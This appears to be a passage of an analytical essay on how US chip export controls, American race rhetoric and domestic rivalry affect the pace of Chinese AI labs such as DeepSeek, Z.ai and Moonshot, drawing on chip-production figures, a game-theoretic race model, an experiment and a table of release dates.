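The Business Times reported that Asian data centres were approaching American customers to replace Chinese demand, and that the hourly price of renting one of Nvidia's B300 chips fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. Rental prices can fall for many reasons, but one would expect a drop if Chinese customers were leaving or about to leave.

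### Training on Chinese chips

Labs can also prepare for tighter controls by moving to Chinese chips, and many have begun to. Chinese suppliers shipped about 41% of the AI chips sold in China in 2025 and Nvidia shipped 55%, according to figures from the market research firm IDC cited by The Decoder. Huawei's production has grown fast. It reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, then about 800,000 Ascend chips of all kinds in 2025. Epoch expects it to make 1.5 million in 2026.

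Chip counts overstate Huawei's strength. Its best chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the performance of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2026 production at the equivalent of 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's at 23 million.

An H200 has more memory than an H100 but computes at about the same speed, so the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong have roughly two-thirds as much computing power as all the chips Huawei will make this year. By holding the H200s back, Beijing helps Huawei find customers but leaves the AI labs with less compute for now.

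Half of Huawei's expected output for 2026 is a version of the Ascend 950 with slower memory, designed mainly for the stage at which a finished model reads a user's request. These chips are less useful for training, but they could still speed up research. A team like Lin's, which uses most of its compute to serve customers, could do that with Huawei chips and keep its Nvidia chips for experiments.

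DeepSeek seems to be buying Huawei chips mainly with the future in mind. In ChinaTalk's summary of the leaked transcript, Liang says that Huawei has allocated DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950s, fewer than larger companies get. On paper, these equal about 8,000 H100s. He says the larger companies need them more, because DeepSeek can "acquire some noncompliant chips", and that he is buying from Huawei mostly to support Chinese hardware. His investors asked more questions about training on domestic chips than about any other subject. He was cautiously optimistic but gave few details.

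Meituan says it has already trained a model, LongCat-2.0, entirely on Chinese chips, which is what those investors were asking about. The claim is plausible. Huawei can link 384 of its chips into one fast system, while Nvidia's comparable rack holds 72, which partly makes up for each Huawei chip being weaker. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* also says that developers have started training some models on domestic chips.

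But Meituan's claim doesn't cover how long the training took or how often it broke down, which other labs would need to know before deciding whether to follow. Meituan has good reason to advertise the achievement and little reason to discuss such difficulties. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's chips trail Nvidia's by more in practice than their specifications suggest, because the software that runs them is much less mature. By "entirely", Meituan may also mean only the training of the final model, and not the earlier experiments it used to work out how to build it.

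Chinese-branded chips can also contain foreign parts. When engineers took apart Huawei's leading chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, they found processors made by TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. If Meituan trained LongCat-2.0 on chips like these, the model is good evidence that Chinese-designed chips can train a modern model, but not that China could replace Nvidia without foreign suppliers. Epoch estimates that with only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

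### Do the controls backfire?

Critics argue that the controls are self-defeating, because a shortage of chips forces Chinese labs to become more efficient and gives Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Hugging Face observes that Chinese chip development has risen along with American controls, and thinks scarcity probably encouraged many of the techniques that Chinese labs have since published.

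The timing is poor evidence that controls spur Chinese labs, because Washington often tightens its rules in response to Chinese progress. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, the government reportedly opened an investigation into overseas chips in August, and the new rule followed in November. The Congressional Research Service concludes that the administration appears to have waited for a Chinese breakthrough before acting. Stronger controls and stronger Chinese AI would therefore tend to appear together even if the controls had no such effect.

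The efficiency argument has some merit. Labs that are short of memory have more reason to invent ways to save it, as DeepSeek did with its attention method, and Z.ai claims a similar achievement for GLM-5.4. Some of these ideas would probably have come later if chips had been plentiful.

A lab can become more efficient and still be worse off overall, though. Suppose the controls leave it with a quarter of the chips it would otherwise have bought, and the shortage pushes it to find a method that halves the compute it needs. It can now do half as much as it could have done without the controls. The controls would help it only if they led to new ideas, ones it would not have had otherwise, that made it more than four times as efficient. If it publishes the method, American labs can use it on their much larger stocks of chips.

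By July 2024, nearly two years after the first controls, scarcity hadn't produced anything like that across the industry. Liang still thought the best Chinese labs were only about a quarter as efficient as the world's leaders. DeepSeek was more efficient, but it faced much the same export controls as its less efficient Chinese rivals, so the controls can't fully explain its success.

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If American labs' compute grows at the same rate, a lab with a twentieth of their compute today has about as much as they had a little over three years ago. But Liang puts DeepSeek only one or two years behind. By this rough calculation, better methods, some of them DeepSeek's own and others borrowed, may be making up for one or two years' worth of missing chips.

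Liang's figures are rough, and a lab's compute needn't grow as fast as the chip market. But the calculation suggests that DeepSeek's efficiency helps a lot but hasn't closed the gap. With more chips, DeepSeek could have used most of the same methods to train larger models.

More compute would make the other labs faster too. Lin's team could do more of the next-generation research that he envied at OpenAI, Moonshot could keep to its six-month schedule, and Z.ai would have a better chance of finishing its three-trillion-parameter model on time. With more chips, Chinese labs might do less of the clever engineering that Lin thought poor labs are forced into. But that engineering is probably worth less than the chips, and the labs behave as if it is, since they keep trying to buy, rent and, in some cases, smuggle more chips.

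Firm-level economic research deals mainly with the cost to the American companies that make the restricted technology. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* quotes an April 2024 study in which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that the controls "impose significant costs on domestic firms". Asia Society worries most about the makers of chipmaking equipment, which may do less research if they lose enough revenue. But the finding doesn't show whether any Chinese lab improved its models faster or slower. A study of that question would have to compare labs that lost access to chips with similar labs that didn't, and the labs keep the necessary figures secret.

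The claim about chipmakers is stronger than the one about labs, because a company that can't get Nvidia chips has to buy from another supplier. Huawei's sales have grown quickly, and the experience should improve its software. Lin suggested that China might one day design a model and the chip it runs on together, which is easier when the chipmaker is nearby. But Beijing has been trying to build its own chip industry since at least 2014, long before the controls on AI chips, so Huawei would have had government support even without the controls.

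The controls also hold Chinese chipmakers back. Without the best lithography machines, Huawei's manufacturing partner SMIC probably can't get beyond 5-nanometre-class chips before the end of the decade, something TSMC did years ago. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire argues that Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia and that Washington should therefore keep the controls. The American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* draws a more modest lesson from the Cold War, when Western export controls delayed the targeted countries in getting technology but didn't stop them permanently.

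Huawei hopes to get around the limit on its factories by stacking layers of circuits. It plans to put the first such Ascend chip on sale in 2030, about two years after Nvidia is due to do something similar with a more advanced process. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030. Even if the controls eventually create a serious competitor to Nvidia, it will come too late for Chinese labs choosing chips for their 2027 models.

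## Whether American racing makes China race

Chip controls affect Chinese labs even if nobody in Beijing cares what Americans say about AI. Some writers think the talk matters too, because when American politicians and companies announce that they are racing China to build the most powerful AI, they push China into a race it might otherwise have avoided.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) fear that China may feel compelled to try to beat America to superintelligence if the story of a race takes hold. They don't think China is obviously trying to do so already, at least in public. Their examples of American race talk include a congressional commission's 2024 call for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build AGI. They also quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and organisations associated with the United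 States invented and spread nearly all of the story that China is already racing.

Their warning is about the future, so China's present restraint doesn't refute it. But China's responses to earlier American advances can show whether it tends to react this way. American ambition can speed up a Chinese lab through the state only if Chinese leaders notice that ambition, see it as a threat and commit resources in response, and those resources reach the lab.

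Chinese officials certainly notice American racing. In 2018 a senior official of the Chinese Academy of Sciences lectured the standing committee of China's legislature on AI. DigiChina, a translation project, published the talk as *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*. The other steps in the argument that American racing makes China race are much less certain.

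### AlphaGo and the plan of July 2017

In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean master of Go. In May 2017 it beat China's Ke Jie, the best player in the world, and Beijing blocked live coverage of the match, according to Axios (2017). Asia Society notes that on 20 July, less than two months after the match, China's State Council published a national plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Many people have since called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked America into a space race.

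Testimony supports this account, as well as the timing. According to CNAS (2017), two professors who advised the Chinese government on AI told *The New York Times* that AlphaGo's games had spurred politicians to invest. The professors were in a position to know, but researchers who want funding also have a reason to say this.

The dates make it unlikely that Ke's defeat produced the plan. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) shows that the State Council finished the document on 8 July, about six weeks after the match. It covers subjects from brain science to pensions and national defence, so the drafters could hardly have started it in May. China had also issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016. CSET's translation, *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, shows that this earlier plan carried out State Council guidance issued in 2015, before AlphaGo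 played Lee.

Much of the research programme was also available by the end of 2016. In *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, Pan (2016) proposed work on big data, crowd intelligence, systems that combine several media, human-machine hybrids and autonomous systems. All five reappear in the national plan. Ke's defeat came too late to inspire these proposals, although Lee's might have helped.

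The White House published a report on the future of AI and a research strategy in October 2016, and a report on AI and the economy in December. The State Council's plan says that the major developed countries were treating AI as a national strategy and publishing plans for it, so China had to seize the initiative. This probably refers to the White House, among others, but the plan's opening assessment mentions neither the White House nor AlphaGo.

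The same assessment gives several domestic reasons for acting, including slower economic growth, an ageing population and environmental limits. Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017) reports that when the plan came out, the vice minister of science and technology presented it as part of China's existing strategy of growth through innovation. An official has good reason to describe a policy as China's own idea, so this is weak evidence on whether America prompted it.

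*China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) contains three readings of the plan by its translators. Rogier Creemers sees a legacy of central planning, "not a moonshot", with some phrases included only to keep parts of the bureaucracy happy. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster think a science ministry drove the plan because it was losing influence and wanted to stay relevant. Elsa Kania puts more weight on rivalry, since China's leaders saw AI innovation as a core part of international competition.

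These readings are compatible. Scientists and ministries already wanted a large AI programme, and AlphaGo probably helped them win politicians' attention and money for it. AlphaGo may therefore have brought the plan forward and made it more prominent without changing its contents much. This partly supports the idea that foreign advances provoke China, but the provocation was an achievement by Google's DeepMind rather than an American politician's announcement of a race.

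The plan's effect on the labs is harder to find. Triolo and Goodrich (2018) report in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* that Chinese technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set targets. The State Council left the choice of technology largely to companies. It asked for AI models with language understanding at their core, but only as one item in a very long list. OpenAI's ChatGPT still took China by surprise five years later.

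### What the state did after ChatGPT

In April 2023, five months after the launch of ChatGPT, the Communist Party's Politburo called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which translators usually render as "artificial general intelligence". In Chinese official documents, the phrase means broadly capable AI, which need not match human intelligence, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the same congressional commission that wanted a Manhattan Project. The Politburo's call therefore doesn't show that China had begun racing to AGI. The Politburo also told officials to guard against AI's risks.

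The same month, China's internet regulator published draft rules for chatbots and similar products. The final rules took effect on 15 August, and the first companies got permission to release their chatbots to the public at the end of that month. One of the state's earliest responses to ChatGPT therefore delayed Chinese products. But the final rules were milder than the draft and didn't apply to models that a company kept for its own research, so officials seem to have taken some care not to slow the labs themselves.

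Z.ai rushed out its chatbot in 2023 and Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund founded DeepSeek, both without waiting for a national strategy. Their decisions fit a simpler account of how American progress speeds China up, in which entrepreneurs see a new product, expect to make money from something similar and start building it.

Talk of a race could still affect Chinese labs through regulation. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that officials and AI companies in both countries use the race as a reason to avoid safety rules. If Beijing avoided safety rules for this reason, Chinese labs could move faster without any extra state money. However, there are recent signs that Beijing is moving towards tighter rules.

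### Different aims

Kyle Chan denies that Chinese policymakers are trying to win the race Americans describe. He told Congress that they want to use AI as a general-purpose technology in factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices, and that AGI is not their goal. In August 2025, the State Council put the widespread use of AI at the centre of its AI policy with an initiative called AI+. The five-year plan that began in 2026 prioritises robots and other machines that act in the physical world, and a new $138 billion state venture fund also targets them.

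Luong leaves open whether China prefers this approach or has simply adapted to a shortage of chips. The State Council's 2017 plan is good evidence that preference explains at least part of it. The plan called for AI in manufacturing, medicine, farming and city management, and set targets for the size of the industry, about five years before Washington restricted AI chips in October 2022. It also called for "first-mover advantage" and world-leading research, so wide use has never been Beijing's only aim.

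Spending also fits Chan's view, though it is weaker evidence. Luong cites estimates that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google together invested at least $350 billion in AI in 2025, while China's main cloud companies invested less than $40 billion. Another estimate of the Chinese figure is as high as $98 billion. A government determined to reach AGI first would presumably want to close that gap, but export controls also limit what Chinese companies can buy. Some of the state help Luong describes, such as subsidies for access to existing models, pays for wide use. But three provinces and regions have also offered to cut cloud providers' electricity bills by up to half, for training models as well as running them.

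Xi Jinping set out a similar vision at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. He asked how people should get along with "thinking machines", insisted on human control and reaffirmed China's support for open-source AI. He also appealed to developing countries, which China hopes to recruit to a new AI organisation based in Shanghai. DigiChina's *Forum* collects specialists' reactions to the speech. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies believes it was the first time Xi had publicly mentioned the specific risk of losing control of AI.

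Kendra Schaefer, an analyst at Trivium China, expects the speech to lead to more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies can publish. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group suggests that, contrary to the usual fear about races, officials have begun to take the dangers of powerful models more seriously as Chinese models have approached the frontier. When those models were far behind, officials could treat the dangers as a distant problem.

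A leader who planned to race probably wouldn't tell an audience he was courting, so the speech alone isn't strong evidence of restraint. Schaefer herself expects China to compete vigorously. The speech also appealed to countries that worry about American dominance, so American ambition may have shaped Beijing's diplomacy more than its research. The subtitle of an essay by the Chinese scholar Di in *China's AI Strategy* recalls Mao's plan to win the countryside before the cities, which also suggests a way of competing with America without copying it.

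US chip restrictions are the clearest case of American action provoking a large Chinese response. Chinese leaders saw a threat and committed resources to meeting it. Chan says that two rounds of restrictions, the first aimed largely at Huawei and the second at AI chips, sent "shockwaves through China's party-state system" and made self-sufficiency a priority. China's latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through the controls.

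But they were reacting to a real loss of supply, and would have had to respond even if no American had mentioned a race. Race talk may have contributed earlier, by helping to produce the controls. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that Jason Matheny, one of the officials behind the controls, had worked at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which urged Washington to out-compete China. But the resulting effort has gone mainly into chip factories, and has not yet replaced the chips the labs lost.

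### State money and the labs

In 2026 the state did put money directly into a leading lab. afraw's *Mandate of AI*, an account of the spring lab tour by a participant who grew up in China, names the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund as the lead investor in DeepSeek. Beijing created the fund to build up the chip industry, and it had never before invested in a company that makes large AI models. Liang himself was reportedly putting in the most money, so DeepSeek didn't depend on the state alone.

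Anthropic announced Mythos, Liang reportedly changed his mind about raising money, and a state fund invested. This is the closest thing to a complete causal chain from an American advance to state money in a Chinese lab. But Liang is a founder rather than one of China's leaders, and he was alarmed by a product rather than a speech. Nobody has shown that the fund invested because of anything America did. It may have wanted an important customer for Chinese chips, which would fit its original purpose.

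That purpose can slow a lab down. afraw had read that DeepSeek's V4 came out late because the company was moving its training software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. Another founder told the visitors that buying Huawei chips was required, then said that his company didn't use them. If that is typical, some of the state's support for the industry goes to Huawei as chip orders and does little for the labs' research.

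Nathan Lambert, who was on the same tour, found the state's support bureaucratic and saw no sign that it influenced how labs design their models. afraw goes further and writes that people in Chinese AI "simply don't think about the race at all". Almost nobody in the labs believed they were close to matching Silicon Valley. Researchers described their ambition in the same modest words, saying they wanted AI to replace them.

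afraw also gives a reason to doubt them. In China the state decides what AI is for, and a researcher facing a group of Westerners with notebooks has every reason to say something harmless. The founders of DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax have all said publicly that they are working towards AGI. Both can be true, since a company can want AGI without thinking of it as a contest between nations. The labs' intense interest in Claude looks more like ordinary commercial and scientific rivalry than a reaction to Washington.

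### What theory says about watching a rival

The best-known formal model of an AI race is *Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a level of skill and chooses how much care to take, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest score wins:

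score = skill − safety

The winner's AI causes a disaster for everyone with a probability of 1 minus its safety level. The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a team minds losing to a rival. At full enmity, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two bitter enemies know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by 0.2. The laggard will give up all its safety before it lets the leader win. The leader can therefore afford a safety level of only 0.2, and the risk of disaster is 80%. With less enmity, the laggard would rather lose safely than win dangerously, so the leader can take more care. In general:

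leader's safety = lead in skill ÷ enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

Knowing more about rivals tends to make the race more dangerous. In one example, each of the two enemies' skills is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.6. If neither team knows even its own skill, both choose a safety level of 0.3 and the risk is 70%. If both know both skills, the leader's advantage averages 0.2 and the average risk rises to 80%. Ignorance makes the teams more careful because neither can tell whether giving up a little safety would change the result.

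The average covers very different risks, and news about a rival is most dangerous when it shows that the race is close. The risk approaches 100% when the teams learn that they are almost level, but falls to 50% when they learn that one is ahead by 0.5.

In the model, a team can go faster only by being less careful about safety, which limits what the model can predict about Chinese labs. Technicians at Moonshot told visitors that safety research was "overrated", and a lab that does little safety research can't gain much time by dropping it.

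Later work gives reasons to qualify the result. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) cites several models of international races in which uncertainty can also encourage countries to take risks, so withholding information from rivals isn't a reliable way to make them careful. The paper also presents its own model, in which two companies choose repeatedly and can see each other's last move. A company can then copy its rival, staying careful for as long as the rival does.

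The result depends on how likely carelessness is to ruin the winner. When constant carelessness carries a 10% or 60% risk of ruin, both companies end up careless in every round. When the risk is 90%, the only equilibrium is for both to start carefully and then copy each other, which keeps them careful throughout. In Armstrong's model, each team chooses only once, so no team can reward a rival's restraint. In a race with many rounds, watching a rival can make a company more cautious as well as more hasty.

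In a 2005 study, the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues argued that a company level with its rivals innovates more when competition gets tougher, because a new product lets it get ahead of them. A company far behind may innovate less, because tougher competition reduces the profit it could make by catching up. In a patent race, where only the winner gets the patent, a distant follower has even more reason to stop.

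Both reactions appeared in China after ChatGPT. Some investors and large companies turned to applications, while Liang and others founded or expanded labs. But a distant second place is less discouraging in AI than in a patent race, because a lab can copy much of what the leader has discovered and find plenty of customers for a slightly weaker model at a much lower price. So an impressive American release is unlikely to make all Chinese labs give up, but it could persuade the weaker ones to spend their money elsewhere.

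### The experiment on falling behind

In an experiment published in July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online and paired them, with each person playing a company that was developing a technology. Some dropped out or failed a test of the rules, which left 338 participants and 2,888 decisions in the main analysis.

In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned them more right away. Players could see each other's previous choice and current position. A game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player who had gone furthest won a prize, but a winner who had often chosen Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. For someone who always chose Unsafe, the risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the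 group.

The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. People facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as people facing 60%, and participants' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. The findings that gave the paper its title came from later, exploratory analyses, which are more likely to turn up patterns by chance.

The largest of these effects was the opponent's last move. In the fullest model, a player who had just chosen Safe had 83% higher odds of switching to Unsafe if the opponent had chosen Unsafe. That would raise an even chance of switching to about 65%. But in the preregistered type of analysis, which allows for differences between pairs, the estimated increase was only 33% and narrowly missed statistical significance. Some pairs may simply have been more reckless than others from the beginning.

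The evidence about falling behind is weaker still, and supports much less confidence than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34%, which would turn a 50% chance into 57%. The effect only just reached significance (p = 0.048), and only in one of the four main models that included position. In two of the others, the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction. The effect also seems to have disappeared or reversed when the player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe.

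The experiment couldn't test whether having a rival makes people hurry, because every participant had one. It also didn't include any companies, which have to satisfy a board, customers or a government. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that the results are associations and don't show that one player's move caused the next.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 role-playing games in which people acted as governments and AI companies. Races usually developed, companies tended to promise governments more safety than they practised, and players often split into American and Chinese blocs. But these findings are the impressions of the organisers, who had designed the game to resemble a race.

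Such games can still suggest what to look for in real companies. If the experiment's larger effect is real, a Chinese lab should respond more to what a particular American rival has just done than to general news that the lab is behind. DeepSeek's fundraising after Mythos fits that pattern, though it is a single case. The games are a poor guide to how much faster a lab would go, because a player can speed up just by choosing Unsafe, while a real lab also has to get the chips.

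## Whether domestic competition matters more than American competition

Each player in that experiment had a single rival, whereas a Chinese lab has dozens. Most of them are Chinese companies that recruit from the same universities and seek money from the same investors. On one view, competition with these companies determines the pace of Chinese AI, and American labs serve mainly as a standard of comparison.

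### The case for rivalry at home

At the AGI-Next summit in January 2026, Tang Jie of Z.ai said that Chinese models, including Qwen and Kimi, are "really chasing each other" (in ChinaTalk's translation), with one ahead and then another. He claimed that Z.ai's GLM-4.5 took the lead when it was released on 28 July 2025, but only for "that particular day".

More Chinese companies keep entering the field. Gul notes that Baidu, Huawei, iFlytek, SenseTime, StepFun and Baichuan maintain their own model families. Xiaomi released its first MiMo models in 2025, and within a year they handled nearly a fifth of the text passing through OpenRouter. The Information's *China’s AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* likens the latest entries to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash all building language models from scratch.

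The best argument for the domestic view is that Chinese labs compete mainly with each other for customers at home. Claude is officially unavailable in China, so a Chinese business that stops using Kimi will usually turn to GLM, Qwen or DeepSeek. A lab can therefore gain on Anthropic and still lose customers at home because another Chinese lab has improved faster.

Chinese labs also undercut one another on price. In February 2026, MiniMax advertised its M2.5 model as "intelligence too cheap to meter", at $1 for an hour of continuous use, according to ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Rings in the Year of the Horse* (2026). Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together reportedly set aside about 4.5 billion yuan to promote their chatbots over the Lunar New Year holiday, and China's market regulator warned companies against destructive competition. In Gordon's comparison, a million tokens of output by July cost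 $15 from Kimi K3, $4.40 from GLM-5.2 and 87 cents from DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

Despite the price war, Z.ai raised the price of its coding subscription by 30% around the launch of GLM-5. Recode China AI's *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up* (2026) reports that Z.ai's shares then rose by over 40% in a day. A lab with a model that customers want can escape the price war for a while, so labs have a strong reason to build one quickly.

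Investors add to the pressure because the start-ups earn so little. 虎嗅网 estimated in August that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot together had annualised revenue of slightly over $2 billion, against more than $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic. The Chinese labs need outside money to keep training large models, and investors compare them with one another. After DeepSeek released R1, one investor asked Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, why he had failed to see DeepSeek coming, according to a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by To Vima.

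Z.ai's share price in summer 2026 shows how much one Chinese lab's launch can cost another. On 22 June, Z.ai's market value briefly reached HK$1.2 trillion, according to 华商韬略's *1.2万亿！中国团队，挑战美国最强AI，一战封神* (2026), although its revenue the year before was only about $106 million. 许 reports that Z.ai sold about HK$31.4 billion of new shares on 9 July and plans to spend the proceeds by the end of 2027. A week after the sale, Moonshot launched Kimi K3, and Z.ai's shares fell about 40% in two days. If Z.ai had sold the same number of shares at a 40% lower price, it would have raised about HK$12.5 billion less for chips and researchers.

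The fall in Z.ai's shares is good evidence that investors consider Moonshot a threat to the company. It is weaker evidence about pace, because Z.ai had already raised its money and its shares had climbed more than 1,100% since January, so almost any bad news could have triggered a sell-off. Investors had also reacted to American policy. 华商韬略 begins its account of the June surge with Washington's order against Claude Fable 5, which made a strong Chinese alternative look more valuable.

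### When competition wastes effort

Fierce competition doesn't necessarily make an industry progress faster. *Neijuan*, or "involution", is the Chinese word for competition that demands increasing work for shrinking rewards. Thorbecke, a columnist, sees this pattern in electric cars, food delivery and solar panels, where scores of companies rush in and cut prices even at the expense of profit. She notes that the head of Baidu has criticised China's glut of AI models.

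The waste matters more in AI because chips are scarce. If ten labs each use a tenth of the available chips to train similar models, none of them can train a model that needs all the chips. Duplication even occurs inside companies. White heard about two teams at one company that worked on the same problem, refused to share intermediate results and raced to have better numbers at the next internal demonstration.

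According to INSEAD Knowledge's *China's AI Involution*, Ming Liao, a professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, thinks China probably doesn't need so many language models, but that whoever survives could be a very strong global competitor. If he is right, today's competition is wasteful but could be useful later. Low prices may also help developers sooner. Luong argues that cheap, open models attract users, whose use helps developers improve the models and attract more users.

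In July, *Z.ai widens lead over MiniMax* (Li, 2026) reported that investors had begun to ask which companies could turn spending on models into lasting revenue. This could slow frontier work, because a lab under pressure to show revenue will reserve fewer chips for research, the problem Lin Junyang described at Qwen.

### Following DeepSeek

DeepSeek has influenced other Chinese labs more than any other domestic company has. Baidu's response to R1 is the clearest example. Its chief executive, Robin Li, had long defended closed models, but in February 2025, less than four weeks after R1's release, Baidu said it would publish the weights of its next model, Ernie 4.5, and it did so on 30 June. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes some Chinese companies as "changing course entirely" to join the new open culture.

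Baidu's decision changed what it published, but not necessarily how fast its models improved. Still, each lab that opens its models gives the others more to learn from. Z.ai's GLM-5 uses three of DeepSeek's designs, including the sparse attention that cuts the computation for long texts by a factor of 1.5 to 2. DeepSeek in turn trained V4 with Moonshot's version of the Muon optimiser.

Some people inside Chinese AI say that other labs rely much more heavily on DeepSeek. According to *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, they told AI Proem that Moonshot had built Kimi K2.5 on DeepSeek V3 and that Z.ai had built GLM-5 on V3.2. One said people in his organisation believed that months of their own experiments could produce worse results than waiting for DeepSeek's next release. AI Proem says these claims are unverified and warns that they understate the labs' own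 work.

Published details support a weaker version of this claim. The makers of Kimi and GLM seem to have used DeepSeek's design but done the expensive training themselves. Kimi K2, the basis of K2.5, has about a trillion parameters, while DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion. GLM-5 has 744 billion, compared with 685 billion for V3.2, and Z.ai pretrained it on 28.5 trillion tokens, which it would have had little reason to pay for if it had started from DeepSeek's finished model. A reader of AI Proem also asked why Kimi and GLM did better than DeepSeek's models on benchmarks if their makers were just waiting for DeepSeek.

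Waiting can still make sense for some labs. Suppose a lab needs four months to pretrain its own base model and two more to turn it into a product. If the lab waits and DeepSeek releases an equally good base model after one month, the lab will have its product after three months instead of six. If DeepSeek takes five months, the lab will need seven. So waiting saves time only if the release arrives before the lab would have finished its own pretraining. The lab also needs something useful to do with its chips while it waits, such as preparing data and tasks for the later stages.

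Many people expected DeepSeek to release V4 before Spring Festival, China's new year holiday, which began on 17 February 2026, but it came out on 24 April. A lab that had put off its own training that winter to wait for V4 would have lost at least nine weeks more than it had planned. Even when a release is on time, every rival gets it on the same day, so waiting can help a lab catch up but not take the lead.

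AI Proem infers from the insiders' claims that big improvements in Chinese base models should cluster around DeepSeek's releases. Kimi K3 doesn't fit this prediction well. It came out twelve weeks after DeepSeek's V4 and was the largest open model yet, with 2.8 trillion parameters to V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion, so Moonshot can't have made it simply by further training DeepSeek's model. K3 does use a variant of DeepSeek's attention method, which suggests that labs hoping to lead borrow DeepSeek's ideas without waiting for its weights.

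### What release dates can show

The timing of model releases before Spring Festival in 2026 looks like strong evidence that Chinese labs set their pace by one another. Nearly every leading lab except DeepSeek hurried out a new flagship in those weeks, and Recode China AI attributes the rush to rumours that DeepSeek's V4 was about to appear. When Moonshot released K2.5 in late January, IEEE ComSoc's *China’s open source AI models to capture a larger share* (2026) described a "domestic arms race" ahead of DeepSeek's expected launch. About two weeks later, GLM-5 replaced K2.5 as the top open model on Artificial Analysis, according to The Star's *ByteDance, Zhipu jolt China’s AI model race ahead of New Year* (2026).

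But labs also had reason to hurry because Chinese technology companies treat the holiday, when people are at home looking at their phones, as a launch deadline. American companies also released Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.3 Codex that month, so the rush could be explained by domestic rivals, the calendar or American competition.

The table lists major Chinese releases, each beside a prominent American release and a Chinese event from around the same time. The Chinese dates for 2026 come mostly from ChinaTalk, White and the blog of Willison (2026), a programmer who tests new models. Some may be off by a day because of time zones.

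| Chinese release | American release near it | Event in China near it |
|---|---|---|
| 26 December 2024: DeepSeek-V3 | OpenAI's o3 preview, 6 days before | Spring Festival, 34 days after |
| 20 January 2025: DeepSeek R1 | OpenAI's o3-mini, 11 days after | Spring Festival, 9 days after |
| 28 July 2025: GLM-4.5 | GPT-5, 10 days after | Shanghai AI conference, same week |
| 1 December 2025: DeepSeek V3.2 | Claude Opus 4.5, 7 days before | None |
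| 22 December 2025: GLM-4.7 | GPT-5.2, 11 days before | Z.ai's stock-market listing, 17 days after |
| 12–16 February 2026: GLM-5, MiniMax M2.5, ByteDance's Seed-2.0, Qwen3.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, same month | Spring Festival, 1 to 5 days after |
| 7 April 2026: GLM-5.1 | Claude Mythos Preview, same day | None |
| 20–24 April 2026: Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-27B, DeepSeek V4 | Claude Mythos Preview, 13 to 17 days before | None |
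| 13 June 2026: GLM-5.2 | Claude Fable 5, 4 days before | Z.ai's sale of new shares, 26 days after |
| 16 July 2026: Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5, 37 days before | Shanghai AI conference, same month |
| 16 November 2026: Qwen4-Max | Inkling 2 Mini, 4 days after | None |
| 23 November 2026: GLM-5.4 | Inkling 2 Mini, 3 days before | None |

Anyone could find a pattern here. GLM-5.2 looks like an answer to Fable 5, and GLM-4.7 like an advertisement for Z.ai's listing. But American labs release models so often that close matches are bound to occur. If their notable releases come at random times, the chance that at least one falls within a given number of days is:

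chance = 1 − e^(−days in the window ÷ average days between releases)

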